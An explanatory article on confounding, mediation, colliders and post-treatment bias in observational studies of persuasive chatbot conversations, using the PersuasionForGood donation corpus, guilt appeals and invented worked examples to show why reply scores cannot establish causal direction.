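# Confounding and covariates in observational studies of conversational AI: why replies measured during a conversation cannot establish causal direction

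## The question and the causal terms it needs

Conversational AI systems, mostly chatbots that run on large language models, can try to change what people believe and do, for example by arguing about politics, recommending a product or asking for a donation. To learn which persuasion methods work, researchers often collect logs of such conversations, or of similar ones between humans, and compare those that succeeded with those that failed. Such a study is observational because the researchers see which messages people received but did not choose them. This leaves open whether a message changed the outcome or only tended to appear in conversations that were already likely to end that way.

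In an invented exchange, a chatbot that raises money for a children's charity asks a man whether he knows the charity's work. He answers, "Not really, and I'm busy." The chatbot writes back that children are going without meals while he makes up his mind, and asks how he would feel about giving nothing. He says he has to go, and he does not donate.

The appeal to guilt may have made the man refuse to donate, since people sometimes resist when they feel pushed. But he was cold before the chatbot mentioned guilt, so perhaps he was never going to give, and his coldness both drew the harsher message and led him to refuse. The log would look the same in either case. With a thousand logs like it, we could see that appeals to guilt and refusals occur together, but we still couldn't tell whether the appeals caused the refusals.

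The persuader is the AI system or human trying to change another person's belief or behaviour, and the target is that other person. A strategy is a type of persuasive move, such as an appeal to guilt or an offer of facts. A reply is what the target says during the conversation, and the term also covers any score researchers derive from it. The outcome is the result researchers want to explain, such as a donation or a changed belief, which they measure after the conversation.

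### What a conversation log contains

A log contains each message in order, who wrote it and usually when. The researcher links the log to a record of the outcome. Some logs come with a questionnaire that the target filled in beforehand. Without one, the researcher has no record of the target's mood at the start of the conversation, or of what he thought of charities the day before, unless he mentioned it.

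To run statistics on text, researchers first turn it into categories or numbers, which is called coding. They write a codebook of definitions and rules for borderline cases, and a human coder or a language model applies it to each message. Each of the persuader's messages gets a strategy label, and each reply gets scores for qualities such as warmth. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026), the donation study discussed in the next section, used a model to score replies for sentiment and interest in donating. A researcher may then average the scores of the person being persuaded over the whole conversation, but this combines replies that came before a guilt message with replies that came after it.

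Whether a human or a model does the coding matters less than it used to. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that recent models agree with attentive human coders about as often as those coders agree with one another, and that models and humans tend to disagree on the same ambiguous texts. Their tasks were yes-or-no labels on political texts, so agreement may well be lower for a scheme with dozens of similar strategies.

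For causal questions, coding errors are a bigger concern when they correlate with another variable in the analysis. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that such errors can distort estimates even when they are small on average. Suppose a coder reads the earlier turns for context, sees a cold reply, and becomes more likely to label the next, ambiguous message an appeal to guilt. Part of the correlation between cold replies and appeals to guilt then comes from the coder. Perfect coding would remove that part, but it still wouldn't establish whether the appeal to guilt caused the man not to donate.

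### Effects as comparisons between potential outcomes

Whether the guilt message mattered depends on what the man would have done without it. At the same point, the chatbot could have sent a plain fact about the charity's work instead. The man therefore has two potential outcomes, which are what he would do after the guilt message and what he would do after the factual one. In *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, Hernán and Robins (2024) define a causal effect on an individual as a difference between the two. The treatment is what the researcher wants to know the effect of, here the guilt message compared with the factual one. The definition has to include the alternative because a guilt message might work worse than a fact but better than an insult.

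Only one of the man's potential outcomes ever happens. No amount of data on him supplies the other, so researchers usually aim at an average over many targets:

$$\text{average treatment effect} = \mathrm{E}[Y(1)] - \mathrm{E}[Y(0)]$$

Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the target donates and 0 if not. Y(1) is the outcome a target would have after the guilt message, and Y(0) is the outcome the same target would have after the factual one. E is the average over all targets, so E[Y(1)] and E[Y(0)] cover the same people. The average effect could be zero even if the guilt message changes what people do, because it could persuade some targets to donate and dissuade just as many others.

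A log gives a different comparison, between the donation rate of the people who got the guilt message and the rate of the other people, who did not. The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose there are 100 targets, 50 of them cold from the start and 50 warm. Ten of the cold targets and 40 of the warm ones would donate whatever the chatbot wrote, and nobody else would, so the guilt message has no effect on anyone. Suppose also that the chatbot sends the message to 40 of the cold targets and 10 of the warm ones, and that within each group the share of donors is the same among those who get it and those who do not. Of the 50 targets who get it, 16 donate (8 cold and 8 warm), or 32%. Of the 50 who do not, 34 donate, or 68%. The message therefore appears to lower the donation rate by 36 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

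Randomisation means letting chance decide who gets which treatment. If a coin toss chose the message, each group of 50 would contain about 25 cold and 25 warm targets, and about half of each group would donate. Hernán and Robins call such groups exchangeable, meaning that if the two groups had swapped messages, the researcher would have expected the same result. Cold targets would still rarely give, but they would be split about evenly between the groups. Chance can still leave small groups uneven, and more data corrects that, but it does not remove the 36-point gap.

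### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A third variable can be related to a treatment and an outcome in several ways, which are easier to see in a diagram where an arrow means "affects". Analysts often include such variables as covariates, a term for any variables in an analysis other than the treatment and the outcome. Including a covariate roughly means holding it fixed, by comparing only conversations that have the same value of it. The effect on the comparison depends on which variables the arrows connect and in which direction.

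A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome, and it makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. The opening exchange may be an example:

guilt message ← coldness → no donation

Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) describe confounding by a client's congeniality in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*. A congenial client draws more positive language from a counsellor and is also easier to satisfy, so positive language accompanies good outcomes whether or not it helps. Holding a confounder fixed removes the correlation it produced. Among the cold targets in the example above, a fifth donate whether or not they receive the guilt message. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* that defining a confounder as a common cause of treatment and outcome is a simplification. Strictly,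 a confounder is a member of some smallest set of variables that is enough to adjust for, and it need not cause both treatment and outcome.

A mediator lies on the way from treatment to outcome. Suppose a chatbot asks the target whether children's welfare matters to her, she says that it does, and having said so she feels bound to give:

question → "yes, it matters to me" → donation

Here, part of the question's persuasive effect works through the target's reply. If the analyst compares only targets who gave the same reply, the comparison leaves out that part of the effect.

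A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed makes its causes correlate even if they had nothing to do with each other. Let a coin toss decide who gets the guilt message, and suppose that both guilt and a bad mood on arrival make a target curt:

guilt message → curt reply ← bad mood

Mood and message are unrelated among all the targets, but not among the curt ones. Curt targets who did not get the guilt message must have had some other reason to be curt, often a bad mood, whereas the message itself could explain curtness in those who got it. So within the curt group, the guilt message tends to go with better moods, and if mood also affects giving, guilt will look more successful than it was. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) points out that this can happen in a randomised trial even when the treatment affects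 nobody's outcome.

In the last two examples the reply came after the treatment. A post-treatment variable is anything that researchers measure after the treatment began, and that the treatment may therefore have changed:

guilt message → next reply

The next reply counts as a post-treatment variable even if the guilt message did not change it, because the analyst usually cannot tell whether it did. Whether a reply is a possible confounder or a post-treatment variable depends on which message the analyst takes as the treatment. The man's "I'm busy" came before the guilt message, so it is a candidate confounder for that message's effect, and the analyst may need to hold it fixed. It came after the chatbot's opening question, so it is a post-treatment variable for the question's effect and may be a mediator, in which case the analyst may need to leave it unadjusted.

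An analyst cannot tell which role a variable plays from correlations alone. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (2023) illustrates this with invented data sets in which a confounder and a collider have about the same correlation with the outcome, roughly 0.8. The analyst should adjust for the confounder but not the collider, and has to know how the variables arose to tell which is which.

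### What was there before the conversation and what arose during it

The target's mood on arrival, the view they already hold, and their reason for talking are all causes in place before the first message. Someone who is fond of a charity is more likely both to open its chat window and to donate. The way people are paired also matters. Zhang and colleagues note that counsellors who work by day may meet more congenial clients than those who work at night, and that an agent free to choose clients could get good results by picking the easy ones. All of these factors can affect the conversation, and because they precede it, they cannot be its effects.

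Everything else in the log arises during the conversation, including the persuader's messages, the replies, the tone and the length. The history is everything the two parties have said before a given message. The policy is the rule, possibly with some randomness, by which the persuader chooses its next message given the history. A chatbot's policy comes from the model, its instructions and the settings that control how much its wording varies. A human persuader's policy may be a script or a habit. A rule such as "when the replies turn cold, try guilt" is a policy even if nobody wrote it down and no designer intended it.

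Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, use these terms to trace how a target's character gets into the persuader's messages:

target's disposition → reply → history → persuader's next message

The disposition also affects the outcome directly, so it can confound the effect of every message that depends on a reply. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both get a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist soon steers the exchange towards civility, while the troll opens with an insult and the exchange escalates. Both people received the same treatment, but they had very different conversations because of who they were. The persuader's messages in a log therefore partly reflect the target. As an extreme example, Zhang and colleagues observe that counsellors say "you're welcome" just after clients thank them, which is no reason to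 train counsellors to say it more.

The average warmth of a target's replies partly reflects how receptive the target was to begin with, but it also reflects what the persuader did during the conversation. The persuader cannot have affected the target's answer to a question about mood asked before the first message. The first reply comes close to this if every target received exactly the same opening line, because differences between first replies then come from the targets and not from the persuader.

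### Three causal questions about a conversation

An estimand is the exact causal quantity a study sets out to estimate. The question "Does guilt work?" could refer to several. One is how outcomes would change if the researcher assigned targets to one persuader rather than another, whatever conversations followed. Another is how outcomes would change if, after a given conversation history, the persuader sent one message rather than another. A third is how outcomes would change if the whole conversation had more of some feature, such as guilt or warmth. Fresh and Shin list these and others, but the others matter mainly once a researcher starts to randomise.

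The puzzle about the man is about one message after one history. Comparing conversations with and without appeals to guilt seems to address the question about a feature of the whole conversation, and that feature is the hardest of the three for a researcher to control. A researcher can assign a persuader by coin toss and, with some engineering, a single message, but the amount of guilt in a whole conversation also depends on the target. If the chatbot appeals to guilt only when people hesitate, a target who agrees to donate in her first reply will never receive that appeal, and her conversation will be recorded as a donation without guilt.

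## What donation dialogues show about strategies, replies and giving

PersuasionForGood is a public collection of 1,017 typed conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Researchers use it mainly to build and test persuasive AI systems. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) expanded the corpus's original ten strategies to 31, gave them to a language model and tested it on simulated donors, using 300 samples from the corpus. A mistake about which strategies work in this corpus could therefore end up in a chatbot's instructions. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses the same conversations to test how well a model can predict the size of a donation from the persuader's messages alone.

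### How the conversations came about

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019, *Persuasion for Good*) recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants first answered questionnaires about personality, moral values and decision-making. The researchers then randomly assigned one member of each pair to be the persuader and the other to be the target. Persuaders saw strategy tips with example sentences, while targets knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Each person had to take at least ten turns, and the researchers encouraged the pairs to continue until they reached an agreement. Afterwards, both people privately entered how much of their pay they wanted to give, and 545 targets (54%) chose to donate.

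Targets' replies in the conversation poorly predicted their donations. In the conversations that the researchers labelled, 236 targets agreed to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. Agreement in the chat therefore counts only as a reply, and the donation entered privately is the outcome. Donation amounts are harder to use than the record of whether each target donated, because Wang and colleagues report an average donation of $0.35, while Petrova and colleagues report $2.17 for the same 1,017 conversations.

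Wang and colleagues write that assigning the roles at random helped to eliminate any correlation between the persuader's strategies and the target's characteristics. This is true of the habits persuaders bring to the conversation, since a pushy persuader was no more likely than a gentle one to meet an ungenerous target. But persuaders could still adapt their strategies to the target's replies.

Four research assistants labelled 300 of the conversations for ten strategies, and the researchers then tested which strategies were associated with donations. Only "donation information", which means telling the target how the donation works (for example, that it comes out of their pay), had a statistically significant association. Wang and colleagues suggested that clear instructions make people more likely to give. They also suggested that targets who already intended to give may have asked how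 to do it, so the information came up in conversations that would have ended in a donation anyway. The strategy appeared mostly later in the conversations, which fits this second explanation rather well. The association could also be due to chance. With ten independent tests and a 5% threshold, at least one strategy would reach significance about 40% of the time even if none were related to giving.

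Two years later, Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *RESPER*, labelled the ways targets resisted in about 500 of these conversations, such as questioning the charity or stalling, and tried to predict refusals from the sequence of labels. The targets' moves predicted slightly better than the persuaders' strategies, scoring 0.62 against 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the two together scored 0.65. Dutt and colleagues describe this as the targets' moves having a greater effect on the outcome. However, the move most strongly associated with refusal was "self-assertion", which they define as refusing without giving a reason, as in "Not today". Someone who says that and then gives nothing has stated the outcome in advance, so the reply predicts well, but a fundraiser learns little from it about what would have changed the person's mind.

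### Forty-one strategies and two scores for replies

Petrova and colleagues reanalysed the whole corpus using a finer scheme of 41 strategies in 11 categories, plus nine labels for turns that do no persuading, such as greetings. Three language models, Qwen3:30b, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Phi-4, each labelled all 10,600 persuader turns. For every turn, the model received up to five earlier turns as context, chose a category and then chose a single strategy within it. The main results use Qwen's labels, and the other two models' labels were used as checks. Only Qwen scored the targets' 10,332 turns, rating sentiment as −1, 0 or 1 and interest in donating as 0, 1 or 2. The researchers averaged each score over the conversation.

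The researchers tested the 22 strategies that appeared in at least 20 conversations. If no strategy were associated with giving, 22 uncorrected tests at the 5% threshold would still produce about one false positive on average. The researchers used two corrections. The Bonferroni method multiplies each p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real association) by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

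Guilt was the only strategy associated with significantly fewer donations. Of the 104 conversations with an appeal to guilt, 34 (32.7%) ended in a donation, compared with 511 of the 913 without one (56.0%; Bonferroni-corrected p < 0.001). Reciprocity, in which the persuader offers something in exchange, was associated with more donations. The donation rate was 72.2% in the 72 conversations that contained it and 52.2% in the others (corrected p = 0.034).

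Petrova and colleagues suggest that guilt provokes resistance by threatening people's sense of free choice (psychological reactance), while reciprocity creates a mutual exchange. They warn that causation could also run the other way in both cases, and their example of reciprocity shows how. The persuader writes, "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." This reads like a reply to someone who has just offered to give. If many of the 72 conversations are like that, the reciprocity label partly reflects the target's earlier agreement to donate.

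The researchers also fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of a donation vary with each variable while holding the others fixed. To measure how well each regression fitted, they used McFadden's pseudo R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{model}}}{\ln L_{\text{null}}}$$

L is the probability that a regression assigns to the donations and refusals that occurred, and the null regression gives every target the same chance of donating. A value of 0 means that the added variables do not help, and 1 means perfect prediction. The strategy categories alone reached 0.015. Adding the replies' average sentiment and interest raised this to 0.082, which is still low. Using the other two models' strategy labels gave almost the same figures, but this does not check the reply scores, because only Qwen produced those.

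When one donor and one non-donor are picked at random, a regression with only the strategy categories gives the donor the higher probability of donating 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A regression with guilt, reciprocity and the two reply scores does so 67% of the time. The replies predict donations better than the strategies do. That could be because receptive people reply warmly from the start, because good persuasion makes replies warmer, or because people who have decided to give say so.

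### Why guilt and refusal might go together

The 23-point gap has several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The simplest is that appeals to guilt put people off. If so, replies should be colder after an appeal than just before it. Early appeals, made before the persuader knows much about the target, should also do harm. And if researchers assigned the appeals at random, targets who received one should donate less often than those who didn't.

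Alternatively, the persuader may turn to guilt because the target is already replying coldly, usually after gentler appeals have failed. The target's resistance would then be a confounder. If so, choosing at random when to use guilt would break the link between resistance and guilt, and the gap would disappear.

The resistance may itself come from a disposition the target already had, such as a dislike of charities. Because the target was anonymous, the persuader could learn about this disposition only from the replies. The order of events would therefore be the same as if the resistance had arisen during the conversation, for example when a target discovered that the donation would come out of their own pay. The questionnaires could help to tell the two apart. If a prior disposition is responsible, the answers should predict both who receives an appeal to guilt and who refuses, and the gap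 should shrink among targets with similar answers. Wang and colleagues did find that more agreeable people were more likely to donate, so some of what mattered was in place before the first message. None of the regressions that Petrova and colleagues report includes the questionnaire answers.

The persuader could be the common cause instead. Someone impatient may be quicker to use guilt and also worse at persuading in general. If so, the same person should do badly even in conversations where they never mention guilt. The corpus should contain persuaders on whom this could be tested, because 1,285 people filled its 2,034 places and many must have taken part more than once. But the released data do not identify individual workers, so nobody can use them to follow one persuader across conversations.

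Petrova and colleagues also measured the sentiment of the reply immediately after each strategy. Replies to guilt averaged 0.02, compared with 0.37 for replies to persuasive messages in general, and 27% of the replies to guilt were negative. We would expect this if guilt puts people off, but we would expect it just as much if persuaders used guilt on people who were already cold and stayed cold. To tell these explanations apart, we would at least need to compare the reply after the guilt message with the reply before it.

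Experiments outside the corpus give some reason to doubt that guilt generally repels people. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 controlled studies, with 7,512 participants, that compared attempts to induce guilt with a neutral alternative. The overall effect was positive but small, at 0.19 standard deviations. That average includes effects on how guilty people felt. The effect on behaviour, which is more relevant here, was 0.16. Appeals that held the reader responsible for the suffering had a smaller effect (0.08) than those that only described it (0.36). The results varied a lot, and most of the studies used a one-off message or asked people to imagine or remember something that made them feel guilty, so an appeal to guilt from a stranger who has already asked twice could still backfire.

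### Early, middle and late guilt

To see whether timing mattered, Petrova and colleagues divided the 104 conversations by when the first appeal to guilt appeared:

| First appeal to guilt | Conversations | Share that ended in a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| None | 913 | 56.0% |

The steep decline fits the idea that persuaders turn to guilt after other appeals have failed, as the researchers acknowledge. It does not fit a simple version of the opposite view, in which guilt does the same harm whenever it is used and persuaders use it regardless of the replies. But guilt might still repel people, and do more damage late in the conversation because the persuader has no time left to repair it.

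The early group is more informative because its persuaders had seen the fewest replies when they chose guilt. Its donation rate was about ten percentage points below the rate without guilt, which Petrova and colleagues mention as a sign that even early guilt does worse. But the group has only 37 conversations, and a rough 95% confidence interval for its donation rate runs from 30% to 62%, so the data are compatible with early guilt doing serious harm or none. After correction for multiple tests, only the late group differed significantly from the conversations without guilt.

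The late group has a further problem. A persuader has no reason to make a target feel guilty once the target has said yes, so late guilt can occur only where agreement has not already ended the persuading. The two would often keep talking after a yes, since everyone had to take at least ten turns, and according to *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) the conversations tend to finish with formalities such as goodbyes.

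This alone can produce a decline like the one in the table. Suppose that 56 of 100 targets will donate no matter what the persuader writes, and that appeals to guilt have no effect. Of these donors, 20 agree in the first third of the conversation, 26 in the second and 10 in the last. At the start of each third, persuaders send an appeal to guilt to some randomly chosen targets who have not yet agreed.

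In the first third, everyone is still undecided, so about 56% of those who receive the appeal will donate. At the start of the second third, 80 targets are still undecided, and 36 of them (45%) will donate. At the start of the last third, 54 are still undecided, and 10 of them (19%) will donate. The donation rate falls even though guilt has no effect and the persuaders consider only whether the target has agreed. If they also preferred to use guilt on the least willing targets, the rates would be lower still.

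The 913 conversations without guilt appeals are the wrong comparison for late guilt appeals, because they include people who agreed in their first few replies. A fairer comparison would use conversations that had gone on equally long without an agreement and in which the persuader then tried something other than guilt. The 15.6% figure does little to establish whether late guilt appeals help, harm or have no effect.

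### Errors in the guilt labels

The three models often assigned different strategies to the same turn. Pairwise Cohen's kappa was between 0.38 and 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All three assigned the same strategy to only 34% of turns. An expert accepted 84 of the 100 labels they reviewed, but accepting a label the model has already assigned is easier than choosing the same label from scratch.

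The models disagreed widely about guilt. Qwen found it in 104 conversations, Phi-4 in 36 and Mistral in 35, but all three found it in only 16 of the same conversations. The gap in donation rates was still between 23 and 24 percentage points with each model's labels, and Petrova and colleagues take this as evidence that the finding does not depend on the model. They add that the donation rate was low both in the 16 conversations all three flagged (37.5%) and in the 63 only Qwen flagged (30.2%), and conclude that even borderline guilt goes with fewer donations.

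The 63 conversations could also reflect biased labelling. Random labelling errors would usually shrink the gap by putting many ordinary conversations in the guilt group, but the doubtful cases had a donation rate at least as low as the clear ones. One possible reason is that the models were given the earlier turns, so a cold reply may have made them more likely to label the next message as guilt. All three models had the same context and could share this error, so similar gaps would not rule it out. Relabelling the messages without the targets' replies would help show how much this matters, although a model would then mislabel some messages that make sense only in context.

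### Covariates or mediators

In their methods section, Petrova and colleagues describe the targets' sentiment and interest scores as covariates. They explain that the scores come from the conversation and so reflect how the target responded to the persuasion, and that observational data cannot establish the causal direction. In their limitations section, they call the same scores "concurrent mediators" and say that separating the effects of strategies from those of replies would require a causal mediation analysis.

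The scores can be both covariates and mediators, because "covariate" describes only their role in the regression, while calling them "mediators" is a causal claim. But neither term determines how the analyst should handle an average over the whole conversation, which mixes possible confounders from before an appeal to guilt with possible mediators from after it.

This makes it hard to interpret how the guilt result changes when the replies enter the regression. When guilt was used, 34 targets donated and 70 did not, compared with 511 and 402 when it was not used, so the odds of a donation with guilt were 0.38 times the odds without it. With reciprocity and the two reply scores held fixed, the ratio was 0.60 and still significant (p = 0.029). Petrova and colleagues report this as a sign that the association survives the adjustment. However, a rough average of sentiment cannot capture everything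 about a target's reluctance, so some confounding probably remains. And if guilt works partly by making replies colder, holding the replies fixed removes some of its effect from the estimate.

The commitment category covers attempts to get the target to act consistently with an earlier statement or a small first step, such as asking for a tiny donation before a larger one. When the regression included only the strategy categories, commitment was associated with 41% higher odds of a donation (p = 0.014). After the researchers added sentiment and interest, the p-value rose to 0.454. They say this could be due to either confounding or mediation.

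Under confounding, persuaders try commitment mostly on people who are already friendly, and those people would have given anyway:

commitment appeal ← warm target → donation

Under mediation, the appeal makes the target warmer, and the warmth leads to the donation:

commitment appeal → warm replies → donation

Telling a chatbot to use more commitment appeals would raise more money in the second case but not in the first. If the second case is true, an analyst who dropped the strategy because of the adjusted result would be dropping one that works. The immediate replies don't show which case is true. Commitment appeals were followed by the warmest replies of any strategy in the study, with an average sentiment of 0.54, but warm people would have sent warm replies after most messages.

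More data of the same kind would not settle the question either. According to *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000), mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds. To test for either one, the analyst adds a third variable and measures how much the original association changes. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* includes two invented data sets in which the estimated effect of the treatment is 1 before adjustment and the third variable is equally correlated with the treatment. In one, the third variable is a confounder, and adjusting for it correctly lowers the estimate to 0.5. In the other, it is a mediator, and adjusting for it lowers the estimate to 0 even though the treatment's total effect is 1.

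## Why the target's replies cannot simply be adjusted for

Because the same reply can be a mediator for the message before it and a confounder for the message after it, researchers can neither always adjust for replies nor always leave them out. The reply is usually a collider as well, because it depends both on what the persuader wrote and on how receptive the target already was:

guilt opening → cold reply → second appeal to guilt

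guilt opening → cold reply ← low receptiveness → no donation

Adjusting for the reply can therefore correct the estimate for one message and bias the estimate for another in the same data. We can show this with an invented example because we know the right answer in advance.

### A chatbot whose strategies have no effect

Suppose 2,000 people talk to a fundraising chatbot. Half are receptive, and 80% of them will donate. The other half are unreceptive, and 20% of them will donate. Nothing the chatbot writes changes whether anyone donates, so the true effect of every strategy is zero. The log does not record who is receptive.

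Suppose a chatbot opens at random with either a neutral fact or an appeal to guilt. Each opening goes to 1,000 people, 500 of them receptive. After the neutral fact, 80% of receptive people and 20% of unreceptive people reply warmly. After the appeal to guilt, 40% of receptive people and 10% of unreceptive people do. Everyone else replies coldly.

| Opening and first reply | People | Receptive people | Donors | Donation rate |
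|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, warm reply | 500 | 400 | 340 | 68% |
| Neutral, cold reply | 500 | 100 | 160 | 32% |
| Guilt, warm reply | 250 | 200 | 170 | 68% |
| Guilt, cold reply | 750 | 300 | 330 | 44% |

The chatbot then sends a second message, which appeals to guilt after 60% of cold replies and 10% of warm ones and otherwise gives another fact.

Among the 1,000 people who get the neutral opening, 350 get a second message that uses guilt. Of these, 100 are receptive and 130 (37.1%) donate. Of the 650 who get another fact instead, 400 are receptive and 370 (56.9%) donate. Guilt seems to lower the donation rate by about 20 points, although it has no effect.

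Adjusting for the first reply removes this error. Whichever message comes next, 32% of people who replied coldly donate, compared with 68% of those who replied warmly. The reply is a confounder here, and adjusting for it is enough because the chatbot's choice of second message depends on nothing else about the target.

The same adjustment creates an error in the estimated effect of the opening. Before adjustment, 500 of the 1,000 people given each opening donate, which correctly shows no effect. After adjustment, there is still no difference among warm repliers, but 44% of cold repliers donate after guilt and 32% after the neutral fact. Guilt therefore appears to raise donations by 12 percentage points among cold repliers, or by 7.5 points on average across everyone.

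This happens because a cold reply is weaker evidence of unreceptiveness when the chatbot has just provoked it. Suppose the guilt opening only ever makes replies colder. Of the 750 people who reply coldly to it, 500 would have replied coldly to the neutral fact too, and 32% of those 500 donate. The guilt opening turned the other 250 cold. Most of them are receptive, and 68% donate. Across all 750, 44% donate.

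In this example the reply only reveals something about the target, but a real reply may also affect what the target does next. Fresh and Shin point out that what people say can shape their later behaviour, because they learn about themselves from it or try to stay consistent with it. If a guilt opening provokes someone into writing "I never give to charities", writing it may make that person less likely to give. Adjusting for the reply would then hide this harm as well as add the false benefit, and both errors would make guilt look better than it is.

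### Guilt anywhere in the conversation

Studies of conversation logs often record only whether a strategy appears anywhere in the conversation, as Petrova and colleagues do in their main comparisons. In the invented data, 1,350 conversations contain guilt in the opening, the second message or both. Of these, 630 (46.7%) end in a donation, compared with 56.9% of the 650 conversations without guilt. Guilt therefore appears to lower the donation rate by about 10 percentage points.

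Now suppose the analyst adjusts for the first reply. Among cold repliers, 40.6% of those who received guilt at some point donate, compared with 32% of those who never did. Guilt now appears to raise the donation rate by almost 9 points in this group and to make no difference among warm repliers. The analyst would have advised against guilt based on the unadjusted result, but might now recommend it for targets who reply coldly.

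This variable combines guilt in the opening message, for which the analyst must leave the reply out of the regression, with guilt in the second message, for which the analyst must include it, so a single regression on the variable cannot be right with or without the reply. The analyst can solve this by estimating the effect of each message separately or by using a method designed for sequences of treatments, such as the g-formula. Counting appeals to guilt does not solve the problem. Fresh and Shin call such a count a dosage and show that it is confounded by the same things as the individual messages.

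Averaging the replies over the whole conversation adds another error, because the average includes replies that came after the message being studied. Suppose that, as with first replies, 40% of receptive people and 10% of unreceptive people reply warmly to guilt in the second message, while 80% and 20% reply warmly to a fact. Among people who got the neutral opening and replied coldly twice, 28.6% of those who received guilt in the second message donate, compared with 23.5% of those who received a fact. Adjusting for only the first reply gave the correct answer for the second message, but adding the second reply makes the answer wrong again.

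In Petrova and colleagues' regression on the donation corpus, no strategy category was significantly associated with fewer donations when the model contained only strategy categories. After they added the average sentiment and interest of the target's replies, calls to action were associated with 30% lower odds of a donation (p = 0.009). Asking people directly to donate may put some of them off, and the adjustment may have removed confounding that had hidden this. Alternatively, direct requests may draw polite, interested replies from people who do not intend to give. Among targets with equally warm replies, those who had received a direct request would then be less willing to donate on average, and the request would look harmful even if it had no effect. The many broken promises to donate suggest that polite agreement was common in this corpus, but the regression cannot distinguish between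 these explanations.

### The general result on post-treatment bias

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum worked out in 1984 what happens when researchers adjust for something the treatment may have changed. Let S(1) be the reply a target would give after the guilt opening and S(0) the reply the same target would give after the neutral one. In a randomised experiment, comparing people who gave the same reply s estimates

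$$\mathrm{E}[Y(1)\mid S(1)=s]-\mathrm{E}[Y(0)\mid S(0)=s]$$

As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes after each opening. The first average covers people who would reply coldly to guilt (750 in the example), and the second covers people who would reply coldly to a neutral fact (500 in the example). The two groups generally differ, so the difference between the averages is not the effect of the opening on anyone.

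The two averages cover the same people if the opening changes nobody's reply. Adjusting also does no harm if replies are unrelated to the outcome, but then there is little reason to adjust. Researchers can partly check whether the opening changes replies by comparing the replies to the two openings. If guilt produces more cold replies, the opening affects replies, but an equal share of cold replies doesn't rule out an effect, because guilt may have made some people's replies warmer and as many others' colder.

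Rosenbaum also recognised that the adjustment can be useful in a study without randomisation, where a reply may stand in for a trait that nobody measured beforehand. Suppose that in our example, human persuaders choose the opening after seeing a profile of the target, and that they use guilt on 70% of unreceptive people and 30% of receptive ones. Without adjustment, guilt seems to lower the donation rate by 24 points. Adjusting for the first reply reduces this to about 12 points, which is still wrong but closer to zero, because the reply partly reflects what the persuaders saw in the profile. With other percentages, the adjustment could make the estimate worse, and an analyst who does not know how persuaders chose their openings cannot tell from the log which has happened.

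Even researchers who run experiments often make this mistake. In 2018, the political scientists Jacob Montgomery, Brendan Nyhan and Michelle Torres reviewed experiments in leading journals in their field and found that nearly half conditioned on a post-treatment variable. Conditioning on a variable includes using it as a covariate, dropping participants because of it, and analysing subgroups defined by it. A researcher who drops targets for giving one-word answers, or who analyses only those who became hostile, therefore does much the same thing as one who puts a reply score in a regression.

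### Using replies to predict donations

Replies can still be included when the only goal is prediction. A charity that wants to forecast its income can use them to estimate which conversations are likely to end in a donation without knowing why warm replies go with giving. The reply scores improved the fit of Petrova and colleagues' regressions. Of the 23 conversations in which the target's turns were mostly negative, only three ended in a donation. The scores were less useful for predicting how much people would give. Among donors, sentiment had only a weak rank correlation with the amount (0.11), and interest had no significant correlation with it.

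A forecast can use only information available at the time. A charity deciding halfway through a conversation whether a human fundraiser should take over cannot use the average sentiment of the whole conversation. It would need a model that uses only the replies so far.

Predictions can also fail when the persuader's policy changes. In the invented data, a model trained only on neutral openings would predict that 32% of cold repliers donate. This would be accurate until the charity switched to guilt openings, when the rate would be 44% because many cold repliers would be receptive people reacting to the guilt. The model would then underestimate donations. Training it on data from both openings, with the opening as a predictor, would fix the forecast, but the charity still could not interpret the difference between 32% and 44% as a benefit of guilt.

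### Conversations that reach a given turn

Researchers often exclude very short conversations because they contain little to analyse. But whether a conversation continues depends on the target, so staying or leaving is in effect a reply. Fresh and Shin note that the same chatbot policy can produce a long conversation with one person and a short one with another. Analysing only conversations that reach the fifth turn therefore conditions on everything that made people stay that long.

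The same problem would arise with the two randomised openings if some people left after reading the first message. Suppose 10% of receptive and 30% of unreceptive people leave after the neutral fact, and 20% and 60% leave after guilt. Of the 1,000 people with the neutral opening, 800 remain, and 430 of them (53.8%) donate. Of the 1,000 with the guilt opening, 600 remain, and 360 of them (60%) donate. A researcher who studied only the people who stayed would conclude that guilt raises donations by about 6 percentage points, but the difference arises only because guilt drove away more people, most of them unlikely to give.

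The error can also go the other way. Suppose instead that everyone stays through the first reply, and then half of those who replied coldly leave, whichever opening they received. Among those who remain, 56% donate after the neutral opening and 53.6% after the guilt opening. The researcher would now conclude that guilt slightly reduces donations. Excluding short conversations therefore does not necessarily make an estimate cautious, and researchers cannot safely guess the direction of the bias without knowing who left and why.

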